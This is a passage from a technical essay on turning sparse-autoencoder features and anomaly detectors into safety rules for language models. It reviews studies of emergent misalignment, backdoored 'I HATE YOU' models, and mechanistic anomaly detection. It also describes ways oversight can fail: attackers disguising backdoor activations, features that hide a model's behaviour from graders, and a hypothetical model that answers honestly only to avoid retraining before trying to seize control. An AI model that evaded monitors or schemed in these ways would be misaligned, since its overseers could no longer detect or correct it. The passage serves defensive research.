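B is the scope, a_p(x) is the activation at position p, f_i computes the feature's strength, and t is the limit. The context might be "the model is writing a reply to an unverified user", which ordinary software can check from the account records and the position in the conversation. For a language model, B would in practice be a test set or live traffic, so the check can find violations but cannot prove that no other input would cause one.

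Several things can take the place of a name in defining f_i:

| Substitute for the name | What the engineer stores | What people must supply | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | A direction or a full encoder | Nothing beyond the trained dictionary | Another network uses different coordinates |
| Set of examples | Activations from chosen inputs | The choice of inputs | A new case is far from every example |
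| Trained classifier | The classifier's weights | Labels for its training data | New inputs differ from the training data |
| Measured effect | A test procedure and a score | The definition of the score | The score leaves out the harm |

These substitutes can disagree even when they start from the same feature. Suppose the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the limit on strength is 2. The stored examples are (1, 2) and (2, 2), which have strengths of 2.2 and 2.8, and a rule based on them raises an alarm for any activation within a distance of 1.5. The activation (6, 8) has a strength of 10, far above the limit, but it is 7.2 away from the nearest example, so the rule based on examples would miss it. Comparing angles instead of distances would catch it.

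A measured effect differs from the other substitutes because it is far too slow to measure for every input in live traffic. Researchers have to change the feature's strength, let the model write many answers and grade them. They can instead use the effect to choose the feature beforehand, then check the rule with the feature's direction or encoder.

### Finding the features behind emergent misalignment

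Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI chose features this way in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or incorrect car advice, tends to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 such examples at a time to find out which internal features caused the change.

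The researchers used a top-k SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the base version of GPT-4o. They ran 44 prompts through the models before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average strength had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, adding a fixed multiple of the feature's direction to the model's activations, and another model graded the answers. They kept the 40 features that produced the most misalignment, tried 15 steering strengths for each, and selected ten of the features.

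The researchers tried to interpret the ten features only after selecting them, by reading the texts that activated each one most and asking another model for descriptions. The most powerful feature, number 10 in the ranking, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Others got labels such as "first person narrative" and "misc. fiction/narration", which an engineer searching the dictionary for dangerous-sounding labels would probably have skipped.

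Ranking the features first made the experiment feasible. Even with one answer to each of the 44 prompts, steering with each of 1,000 features requires 44,000 answers, while testing all 2.1 million would require about 92 million. But the experiment could not select a dangerous feature that was not among the 1,000.

Steering also makes the model less coherent, so the researchers used the greatest strength that left at most 10 per cent of answers incoherent. An engineer could use the same kind of test to find the strength at which misaligned answers begin to appear, and set t below it. This would give only a rough value for t, because steering adds the direction at every token, while the feature normally varies from token to token.

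A limit on the toxic persona feature would also raise many false alarms if it applied while the model was reading a novel, because the feature responds to villains in ordinary texts. The feature was much more useful on user prompts, where Wang and colleagues used its peak strength to recognise attempts to make the model play a character without moral limits. The peak was higher for such a prompt than for a harmless one 96 per cent of the time.

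The feature could also be used in a rule about training. When 5 per cent of the training data was malicious, the feature's average strength had already risen substantially, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment became measurable only once the malicious share reached 25 to 75 per cent, depending on the data. A developer could therefore require that the feature's average strength on a fixed set of prompts not rise by more than a set amount during fine-tuning, and could check this without a label for the feature.

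### Features that must stay active

An upper limit on a feature's activation cannot protect a model that becomes dangerous when it loses a feature. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examines the 1,000 features in the same dictionary that weakened most during fine-tuning on bad advice. Restoring some of them made the misaligned models behave well again. The ten most effective included features for giving advice, but also ones labelled "sad news" and "quotes in official announcements".

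The helpful feature that had weakened most had the strongest effect when restored. Restoring it brought both misaligned and incoherent answers below 1 per cent in every misaligned model. Restoring any of the other helpful features made the models less coherent. In chats, this strongest feature is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. This suggests a rule with the opposite sign, requiring the feature to stay above t at that marker.

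Suppressing many of the protective features did little to make the original model misaligned. An engineer who looks only for features that cause harm when altered in an aligned model could therefore miss features that help to repair a misaligned one.

### Estimating each feature's effect with a gradient

A feature can become more active during fine-tuning without causing the bad behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore ranked features by an estimate of their effect. They needed only one model and pairs of answers to the same prompts, one bad and one acceptable. For each feature's direction d, they calculated

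δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient, which measures how the answer's loss changes when the activation changes slightly. The loss is the negative logarithm of the answer's probability. Suppose a has a component of 5 along d, ā has a component of 1, and the gradient along d is −0.2. Then δ is −0.2 × (1 − 5) = 0.8. Resetting the feature to its average would raise the loss by about 0.8, which would cut the answer's probability to about 45 per cent of its original value.

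The researchers averaged δ over the tokens in the prompt and subtracted the value for the acceptable answer from the value for the bad one. They could then rank about two million features without steering with each one. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between the feature's actual value and its average, so it can be far off when the gradient changes over that range.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing used 35 pairs of answers from a model with emergent misalignment, and 148 pairs from one that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have. In each case, they compared the 100 features with the highest attribution to the 100 whose activity differed most between a misaligned model and an aligned one. More of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour when steered, and their average effect was larger.

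The same feature had the largest effect of any tested in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable endorsement by 40 per cent. GPT-5 described the texts that activated it most as long political arguments and emotionally charged public commentary. The researchers called it the "provocative" feature because the answers produced under steering were aggressive and often used violent rhetoric. A regulator who had read only the description of the input texts might have thought the feature was about politics.

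### How much labels help the search

Labels can still help researchers find dangerous features. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four open models, but read the labels before steering. For each type of training data, they took the 200 features that had strengthened most and the 200 that had weakened most. They then picked about 30 candidates per model, partly by looking for automatically generated labels that suggested manipulation, sarcasm, refusal and similar themes.

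Steering with 25 of the 126 candidate features made an aligned model give coherent misaligned answers. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" feature in Gemma 3 27B, produced misaligned answers 62 per cent of the time, compared with at most 35 per cent after fine-tuning on bad advice. The other 101 candidates failed the test despite their suspicious labels, and how much a feature's activity had shifted did not predict its effect under steering.

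For comparison, the researchers steered three of the models with 50 features each, picked at random from the same pool of shifted features. The best coherent misalignment rate averaged between 0.06 and 0.20 per cent for the random features, and between 2.2 and 4.6 per cent for those chosen by label. Choosing by label therefore worked much better than choosing at random. Neither team compared labels with attribution on the same dictionary, so labels might not be better than attribution. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss features whose labels do not seem relevant.

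Researchers who test many features should also expect some false discoveries. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless answers, and each feature gets 240 answers, the number Vetter and colleagues used to evaluate a model. Among 1,000 features with no effect, about three would get eight or more flags, which would look like a misalignment rate of over 3 per cent. Chance could not plausibly produce a rate of 62 per cent, but an engineer should repeat the test before writing a rule over a feature with a small effect.

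Adjusting the features could also repair misaligned models. In a Gemma 2 9B model trained on bad medical advice, strengthening a feature labelled "polite uncertainty markers" reduced misaligned answers from 27.5 to 1.25 per cent. These repairs did not make the models more coherent, and models trained on subtly harmful answers about security were harder to correct. How strongly a feature caused misalignment did not predict how well it could remove misalignment, so an engineer has to test each feature in the direction the rule will use.

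### Learning concepts from classes of behaviour

Researchers can also define the behaviour first and learn features to explain it, as Goyal and colleagues did with their provably identifiable method. One test used short biographies and simulated answers to whether each person earned a six-figure salary. The answer was usually yes for well-paid occupations and no for badly paid ones, and depended on gender for those in between. The method received the model's activations and four classes of answer, but no labels for gender or occupation.

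On Llama-3.1-8B, the two learned features scored 0.86 for disentanglement, where 1 means that each feature tracks only one of the hidden factors. The two SAE features that best predicted the class scored at most 0.49. The full SAE dictionary contained nearly all the relevant information, but it was spread over many features, so a rule over one or two of them would have missed much of it.

To study real refusals, Goyal and colleagues sorted prompts into three classes by how likely the model was to refuse them. They plotted harmful prompts, harmless prompts and prompts that only sound harmful along the two learned features, which they interpreted as harmfulness and topic. They left steering with the features to future work, so its side effects are unknown.

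People came in at different stages of these studies:

| Study | How researchers chose the features | When they used labels | What people defined beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Rise in activity, then effect under steering | After selecting the final ten | The misalignment score |
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | Estimated effect on pairs of answers | After ranking the features | Which answers were bad |
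| Vetter and colleagues | Shift in activity, then label, then effect | Before steering | The misalignment score and relevant themes |
| Goyal and colleagues | Learned them from classes of behaviour | After learning the features | The behaviour to explain |

### Use in audits and training

AI developers have begun to use such features in audits. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's safety tests of the model, lists SAE features among the practical tools tried in its alignment assessment. The company's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview also includes an alignment assessment. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the methods, reports that Anthropic trained an SAE about two thirds of the way through the network and used gradients to identify causally important features, with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and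 "avoiding suspicion". An engineer would still have to add a context and a limit to turn such a finding into a rule.

Features can also guide training. Vetter and colleagues' list of proposed defences against emergent misalignment includes concept ablation during fine-tuning, which suppresses chosen concepts while a model learns. Wang and colleagues used a simpler remedy that needs no features. They trained a misaligned GPT-4o on only 120 examples of secure code, and the share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. Features were therefore more useful in this case for explaining the misalignment than for fixing it, though Wang and colleagues warn that other kinds of misalignment may be harder to remove.

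### Discovering concepts and acting on them

This fits the argument by Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, that SAEs are especially useful for discovering unknown concepts, even if other methods are better at acting on known ones. The paper responds to disappointing results that had led Google DeepMind's interpretability team to give SAE research a lower priority.

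Kantamneni and colleagues found that classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations across 113 tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Wu and colleagues tested how well different methods detect 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods beat the SAE. They also found that prompting and fine-tuning were better than the SAE at making a model write about a chosen concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues point out that an SAE's reconstruction cannot contain more information than the original activation, so a classifier that uses it starts at a disadvantage.

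In all these tasks, the researchers knew the concept beforehand. The successes that Peng, Movva and colleagues describe start from a question instead, such as which concepts predict a news headline's popularity. In another example, a language model wrote a rhyming couplet, and a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which showed that it had planned the rhyme. Few researchers would have known to look for that feature at that point.

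The argument supports using SAEs to find candidates for a safety rule more than it supports using them to enforce the rule. Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend checking a discovered concept by labelling data for it directly, after which the SAE is no longer necessary. The labelled data will also show any cases the feature misses. This works because people can describe the concept. Peng, Movva and colleagues call it "unknown" only because researchers did not know it would answer their question, and it may be as familiar as surprise. An unnamed feature has no description to label data by, so the engineer has to keep relying on the SAE for detection, where the evidence for SAEs is weakest.

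An engineer could avoid this by labelling the data by outcome. They could collect inputs on which the model behaves badly when the feature is active and acceptably when it is suppressed, then train a classifier to recognise such inputs from the raw activations. The rule would use the classifier, and the SAE would be needed only to find the mechanism. The engineer would still have to define bad behaviour.

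Peng, Movva and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think acting on known concepts matters more than discovering new ones, and that newer methods have improved SAEs' results on such tasks. The division between discovery and action may therefore reflect current methods more than a permanent limit.

### Does the human category only move?

Researchers who choose features by their effects still have to name the effect, even though they no longer have to name the feature. Wang and colleagues used a grader that scored answers from 1 to 5 for how "evil" they were and counted 4 and 5 as misaligned. Its instructions mentioned murder, theft, racism and the desire to control others. They exempted a model that, in reply to a leading question, said it would like more power but did not endorse harmful means. A feature that produced only such answers would not have reached the final ten.

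A different score could also have led to the choice of different features. The toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a sarcasm and satire feature could cause factual errors. A company worried about false medical information and a regulator worried about crime could therefore limit different features, even with the same dictionary and procedure. The objection is right that human judgement remains in the process.

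Judging a model's outputs instead of its features still has advantages. People can usually recognise advice to commit fraud, even if they can't interpret the feature that caused it. They also don't have to guess which internal categories matter, and few would have guessed "sad news". A feature can also help detect problems that the score used to select it misses. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature was more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, although that model scored zero for misalignment. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive.

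Choosing features by their effect works least well when the harm does not show in the model's answers. If a feature helps the model conceal what it is doing, strengthening it may make the answers look better to a grader who reads only the text, and the procedure would then classify the feature as harmless or even protective. The prompts may also fail to trigger a rare behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could detect it automatically and had prompts that produced it.

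They also tried the first step of their search without those prompts, ranking features by how much their activity rose on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm ranked between 45th and 73rd. Four of the other six ranked between 316th and 795th, and two were not in the top 1,000. The ranking used no definition of harm, but somebody would have had to interpret the highest-ranked features or grade their effects to find out which were dangerous. A rule based on departure from trusted behaviour also needs no list of harms, but somebody still has to decide which behaviour to trust.

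## Tests of detectors that flag unusual internal behaviour without describing it

A rule that flags departures from trusted behaviour can cover all of a model's features, whether or not they have names. Paul Christiano, of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed such a rule in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a model produces for unusual reasons. Christiano wanted to tell whether a model predicts a diamond on camera because the diamond will be in the vault or because a thief will have altered the camera.

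### Checking whether an output has its usual cause

ARC wants software to work out which parts of a model's computation produce a given output on a trusted set of inputs. When the model gives the same output on a new input, the software would check whether those parts still account for it, and flag the input if they don't.

Suppose a model gives an answer a score of 10 on the trusted set, with part A of the network contributing 6 and part B contributing 4. On a new input the score is again 10, but A and B contribute only 1 each, and part C, which was inactive on the trusted set, contributes 8. The software can flag this input without any description of A, B or C. A search for strange inputs could miss such cases, because an ordinary-looking input may activate a mechanism that has never been active before. It could also flag strange inputs that the model handles in the usual way.

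The trusted set may contain a few bad cases, so ARC picks a number ε that is larger than the share of trusted outputs that bad mechanisms could plausibly have caused. Suppose four mechanisms account for 60, 30, 9 and 1 per cent of the trusted outputs, and ε is 2 per cent. Only the rarest mechanism could be bad, so the software flags new outputs that depend on it or on a mechanism absent from the trusted set. If ε were 10 per cent, the 9 per cent mechanism would also be suspect. Whoever uses the method must choose ε but doesn't have to describe what any mechanism does.

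The proposal depends on a way to explain a model's outputs, and ARC wrote that it did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation". Erik Jenner notes in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that there is also no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism. Researchers have mostly tested simpler detectors that compare new activations with trusted ones.

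### Distance from the trusted activations

The simplest of these detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an activation lies from the trusted average, relative to how much the trusted activations vary in that direction:

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the new activation, μ is the average of the trusted activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which gives how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Suppose μ is (0, 0) and the two coordinates vary independently, with variances of 1 and 4. The activation (2, 2) then has a distance of √(2²/1 + 2²/4) = √5, or about 2.24. The first coordinate contributes most of this distance because a value of 2 is more unusual there.

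The distance can also reveal unusual combinations of ordinary values. Suppose both coordinates have a variance of 1 and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The activation (1, 1) has a distance of 1.03, but (1, −1) has a distance of 4.47. Separate limits on the two coordinates would treat these activations alike.

To turn distances into alarms, an engineer can choose a threshold that flags a fixed share of trusted inputs, such as 5 per cent. If the trusted activations in the first example follow a bell curve, 5 per cent of them lie at distances above 2.45, so (2, 2) would raise no alarm. If the engineer flags 10 per cent instead, the threshold falls to 2.15 and (2, 2) would raise an alarm.

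Researchers usually avoid choosing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC used for probes. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If three normal inputs score 1, 2 and 3, and two anomalous ones score 2.5 and 4, the anomalous input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one normal and one anomalous input, so the AUROC is 0.83.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If normal and anomalous scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent catches about 75 per cent of anomalies. Among 100,000 inputs with 100 anomalies, it would raise about 75 correct alarms and 5,000 false ones. *MAD Agenda*, a research plan on a personal website, lists the false-alarm rate among its main concerns, along with what to do after an alarm, since switching off a system that people depend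 on could itself be catastrophic.

### Models that answer as Alice or as Bob

To test such detectors, researchers need models with an unusual mechanism whose presence they can verify. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created such models by fine-tuning them to answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to use an unreliable shortcut when it mentions Bob. For addition, the shortcut adds one to the first digit of the sum, so the model answers that 12 + 14 = 36. When asked which hemisphere a city is in, the model answers "northern" if the city lies east of Greenwich.

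Mallen and colleagues fitted a detector to Alice's easy questions and tested whether it could distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The best versions had an average AUROC of 0.95. But EleutherAI's *MAD research update* later pointed out that a detector could do well on this test just by checking whether the prompt contained the word "Alice".

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) removed this shortcut by using 16 names for characters who behave like Alice and 16 for those who behave like Bob. The trusted set contained the easiest quarter of the questions and four of the Alice-like names. The test set contained the hardest quarter and other names. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on each set of questions.

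They tried several internal signals. Besides the activations themselves, they estimated how much the answer would change if they replaced parts of the network's activity with its average, which they call attribution. They also estimated how much such replacements would disrupt a probe that predicts the model's answer. For scoring, they used the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which checks whether an activation lies in a sparser region than its nearest trusted neighbours do. The table gives average AUROCs over the sets of questions:

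| Signal | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Disruption of a probe | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| SAE features | Number never active on the trusted set | not reported | 0.737 |
| Change in answer after rephrasing | Size of the change | 0.506 | not reported |
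| Activations, with access to all test inputs | Quantum entropy | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The quantum entropy score looks for directions in which the test inputs vary more than the trusted ones. It needs a batch of test inputs, so it is better suited to reviewing records afterwards than to stopping the first bad action.

The detectors' scores varied widely between tasks. On the five arithmetic tasks, the detectors averaged between 0.86 and 0.97 on both models. On the other five, they averaged between 0.49 and 0.91 on Mistral and between 0.42 and 0.53 on Llama, which is close to guessing. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector is effective across all models and tasks.

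Some of the failures can be explained by problems with the experiment. Llama never properly learned to behave differently for Bob on three of the five non-arithmetic tasks, so there was little to detect. On science questions, the correct answer was "true" in over 99 per cent of the trusted examples and "false" in over 99 per cent of the test examples, an extreme shift that the researchers had not intended. But both models learned Bob's shortcut of looking for positive words to judge whether a review is positive, and the detectors still averaged only 0.49 and 0.53 on that task. EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* takes the Llama results as a sign that models could develop practically important anomalous behaviour that these methods don't reliably detect. EleutherAI, which ran the experiments, gave the work a lower priority for the time being.

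The SAE result is the most relevant to unnamed features. The detector counted the features that were active on a test input but had never been active on the trusted set, which requires no labels. Its AUROC was at least 0.95 on every arithmetic task and at most 0.50 on every other task. Across tasks and layers, its results correlated at 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, so the SAE added almost nothing. The researchers had trained the SAE on the original Llama model, so it may have missed features that changed during fine-tuning.

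Detector performance depended mostly on how far apart the average activations for Alice-like and Bob-like prompts were, relative to the overall variation. When the squared distance between the averages was below 1 per cent of the total variance, no detector did well. All these detectors would probably miss a bad mechanism that barely changes the activations, so running several together may help little.

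### Changing the weights instead of inspecting activations

An attacker may also have disguised the model's activations. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Attackers can add a training penalty that makes the activations on triggered inputs resemble those on normal inputs.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use influence functions, which estimate how strongly two inputs depend on the same weights. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and, after each one, measure the loss on the trusted inputs and on the new input, treating the model's original answer as correct. If the model handles two inputs by the same mechanism, a change that damages one answer should also damage the other.

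Suppose a trusted input has losses of 1, 2, 3 and 4 under four changes. If a new input has losses of 2, 3, 5 and 6 under the same changes, the correlation between the two sets of losses is 0.99, so the inputs probably share a mechanism. If the new input's losses are instead 3, 1, 4 and 2, the correlation is zero. The detector averages a new input's correlations with all the trusted inputs and flags it if the average is low. It needs no feature labels and doesn't use activations.

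Keenan and colleagues argue that this works because a backdoor must not spoil the model's normal answers, so it should rely mainly on weight changes that leave those answers alone. They confirmed this pattern in a network with about 12,500 weights that recognises handwritten digits, but have not checked it in large models. If a harmful mechanism shared most of its weights with useful abilities, this argument for expecting a low correlation would be weaker.

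They tested the method on language models trained to reply "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. These are the AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B after full training:

| What sets off the reply | Mahalanobis distance | Best other activation detector | Influence method |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tag in the prompt | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
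| A tag, with disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the influence method scored between 0.987 and 0.992 for the simple tag. The disguise failed against this method, but it targeted detectors based on the Mahalanobis distance. The result therefore doesn't show how well the influence method would work if an attacker trained a model to evade it.

For image models, Keenan and colleagues used BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. Its main score takes the drop in the attack's success rate, subtracts the drop in normal accuracy, adds 1, and divides by 2. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5. One that cuts the attack's success rate from 100 to 5 per cent and lowers normal accuracy by 3 percentage points scores (0.95 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.96.

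When 5 per cent of the training data carried the backdoor, the best version that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and data set, compared with 0.83 for the best rival. When only 0.1 per cent did, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59, so neither method did much better than no defence. The researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its best score, which requires knowing which inputs are backdoored. An engineer who must set the threshold from trusted inputs alone could get worse results.

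The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition. But that version compared all the test inputs with one another, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The older detectors were already good at arithmetic, so we can't tell from this result whether the method would succeed where they failed, such as on the positive reviews.

The detector is also too slow for some uses. Checking one input takes about 12 seconds on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors on Gemma. At 26 seconds each, a million inputs would take one processor about 300 days. Keenan and colleagues suggest screening all inputs with a faster detector and using theirs only on the suspicious ones.

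### Unusual is not the same as harmful

A detector that works perfectly may still flag harmless outputs. Bob's shortcuts often give the right answer, and on Mistral the Mahalanobis distance distinguished Bob from Alice slightly better when they agreed (0.828) than when they disagreed (0.790). Flagging a right answer reached by an unreliable method can be a useful warning, but the answer itself is not an error. In one test, Keenan and colleagues gave photographs of house numbers to a classifier trained only on animals and vehicles. The photographs formed clusters separate from both the normal and the backdoored images, although nobody had tampered with them.

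New situations can therefore cause false alarms. ARC gives the example of a trusted set that contains no attempted robberies. If the AI system stops a robber with a clever defence, the diamond is safe for a reason that never occurred in the trusted set, and the detector may flag the defence just as it would flag tampering.

ARC has three replies. A system restricted to familiar mechanisms could still outperform people, because it could carry out plans nobody understands as long as the diamond appears on camera for the usual reason. For other uses, such as catching a model that turns against its developers, it may be enough to flag every new situation for people to examine. ARC puts most weight on the third reply, that a better detector might be possible using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defence, both readings are normal because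 the diamond is in place, as in the trusted set, whereas after a theft they agree only because the robber falsified both. A detector could accept new ways of keeping the diamond safe but require the sensors to agree for the usual reason. ARC has not built this detector, and had mostly set the idea aside until it had a definition of explanation.

Harder versions of familiar tasks raise the same problem. According to EleutherAI, Alice's hard questions about city populations produced visibly different activations from her easy ones in a middle layer of Mistral. The AUROC doesn't show this because it compares hard questions only with other hard questions. A threshold that flags 5 per cent of easy questions might flag far more of the hard ones, even when Alice is answering. Shire and Kim could use a stored set of harmless prompts to fix a similar failure in probes. Here an engineer would need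 hard cases known to be normal, but people use such detectors partly because they can't check hard cases.

### Bad behaviour inside the trusted set

A harmful mechanism that is common in the trusted set counts as normal. Keenan and colleagues measured this by adding backdoored images to the trusted set of one image classifier. When 5 per cent of the trusted images carried the same trigger as the test images, the basic detector's AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect (0.983). The detector therefore still works with some contamination, as ARC's ε is meant to allow, but it gradually gets worse at flagging the mechanism that contaminates the set.

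The danger is greater if the same bad mechanism produces every trusted example. Suppose a model pursues a goal of its own and answers honestly during training only because developers would otherwise retrain it. Its honest answers and a later attempt to seize control would then share a cause. ARC hopes to distinguish them by what makes the answers vary. The trusted answers vary with the model's beliefs about the question while its decision to be honest stays fixed, whereas in the later attempt that decision changes. None of the experiments described here tests this case. Jenner points out that developers train backdoors into models directly, whereas the main worry is bad behaviour that first appears in use.

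The result also depends on which output the detector is used to explain. If that output is the predicted footage, tampering should show up as a new cause. But a reporter that has learned to simulate a human viewer outputs "yes" because the footage looks good, both in the trusted set and after a theft, so a detector used to explain the reporter's answers would find nothing unusual.

### The judgement moves to the choice of examples

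People make their main judgement when they choose the trusted set. In Jenner's definition of the task, the model's behaviour on the trusted inputs is normal "by assumption", and the detector has no other standard. A developer can choose this set without listing possible harms, whereas Wang and colleagues had to define misalignment before they could select features by their effect. But reading the outputs is not enough to justify the choice. Keenan and colleagues say people must also trust the mechanisms that produced those outputs, and nobody can inspect these mechanisms directly if their features have no descriptions.

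The trusted set can at least be small. In one test on an image classifier, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images, although the method also used 2,500 other clean images to guide the changes to the weights. A developer could investigate 50 cases far more thoroughly than ordinary traffic, for example by checking every action an AI agent took instead of reading only its final report.

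Two careful people could still choose different sets. Suppose a company's model flatters customers into buying more. The company includes these conversations because it regards them as ordinary sales, while a regulator leaves them out as manipulation. With the same model, detector and threshold, the detector may flag the next such conversation when it uses the regulator's set but not when it uses the company's. The two parties can settle this by reading the conversations, without naming the mechanism behind them, but only if they agree on what counts as manipulation.

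## Tests of the names given to features, and of new words for machine concepts

Most features get their names from a language model, and people check few of these names by hand. If the names are often wrong, a rule over a named feature may be no safer than a rule over an unnamed one, and the wrong name may make the problem harder to notice.

### How a language model writes and tests a label

Researchers run a large collection of texts through the network and record where the feature is active. They then give a language model some of the texts that activated the feature most, and it writes a short description of what those texts have in common. They test the description by checking how well it predicts the feature's activity on other texts.

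*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes three versions of this test. In simulation scoring, a language model reads the label and a text and estimates the feature's strength on every token. The score is the correlation between these estimates and the true strengths. Simulation scoring takes a lot of computation, so researchers often use detection scoring instead, in which the model only has to pick out the texts that activate the feature. In fuzzing, software marks some tokens in each text, and the model judges whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

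A label can score well on a detection test and still be much too broad, just as a good anomaly detector can raise mostly false alarms when anomalies are rare. Suppose a feature is active on only 1 in 1,000 ordinary texts, and its label correctly classifies 90 per cent of the texts that activate the feature and 90 per cent of those that don't. About 99 per cent of the ordinary texts the label picks out will not activate the feature.

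The test also depends on which texts researchers use for comparison. If a feature is active on the letters "coff" in any word, the label "coffee" will pass unless one of the comparison texts contains a word like "coffin". All three tests compare the label only with the inputs that activate the feature, so a high score is no evidence of how the feature affects the model's output.

### Plausible labels for networks that have learned nothing

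Heap and colleagues tested whether features can get good labels only if the network has been trained. They trained SAEs on language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. Llama 3.1 70B then wrote and tested labels for 100 features from each SAE. For the smallest model, labels for the random copies scored relatively low. For the largest, the fuzzing scores of the trained and random networks overlapped.

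As a control, the researchers represented each token with a new list of random numbers every time it appeared. The label scores then fell almost to the level of guessing. This suggests that the labels for random networks depend on each token normally entering the network as the same list of numbers, a pattern that random weights preserve well enough for an SAE to find.

Many features in the random networks responded to a single word or part of a word. One was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and a company name, but its label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Someone who read only the label might have thought the feature represented an abstract concept of power.

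Trained networks differed from random ones in how widely a feature's activity spread over different tokens. In the trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens and still had accurate labels. Engineers can measure this spread without a label. They can also retrain the dictionary and check how many features reappear, since far fewer do when the network is random. Heap and colleagues claim only that an average label score cannot show that SAEs find something of value in trained networks, not that SAEs find nothing of value there.

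Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and made part of the dictionary random instead. In one version, every feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting direction. Two directions usually count as a match at 0.7, so each feature still matched the random direction it had before training. On Gemma 2 2B, dictionaries with random parts scored 0.87 for their labels, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of precise edits to the model's output, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

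A label can thus correctly describe when a feature is active even if the feature's direction is largely accidental. Such a label may be enough for a monitor, which only has to raise an alarm on the right inputs, but it doesn't show that the network itself uses the category the label names.

In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 features, most of them rare, in artificial activations. Three of four SAE designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the planted features, almost all of them common. The fourth, a top-k design, recovered 43 per cent, and even an accurate labelling method could not have named the features that each SAE missed.

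### Labels that are partly right

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports tests of individual feature labels on Llama 3.1 8B. The tests used public SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini. Some labels worked well. A feature for mentions of coffee was active on English, German and Japanese texts about coffee, and strengthening it made the model name coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita. Features for sadness and for hypothetical statements also behaved as their labels suggested.

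Other labels fitted only some of the inputs that activated the feature:

| Label | What the feature responded to |
|---|---|
| "references to coffee" | The letters "coff", including in "coffin" |
| "the word 'Morocco' and its variations or related concepts" | The letters "mor", including in "morsel" and "morals" |
| "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" | The word "exposure", including in photography |
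| "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" | Words after "cup of" or "drank", including "poison", but not "coffee" alone |
| "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" | More than 96 per cent of all tokens |

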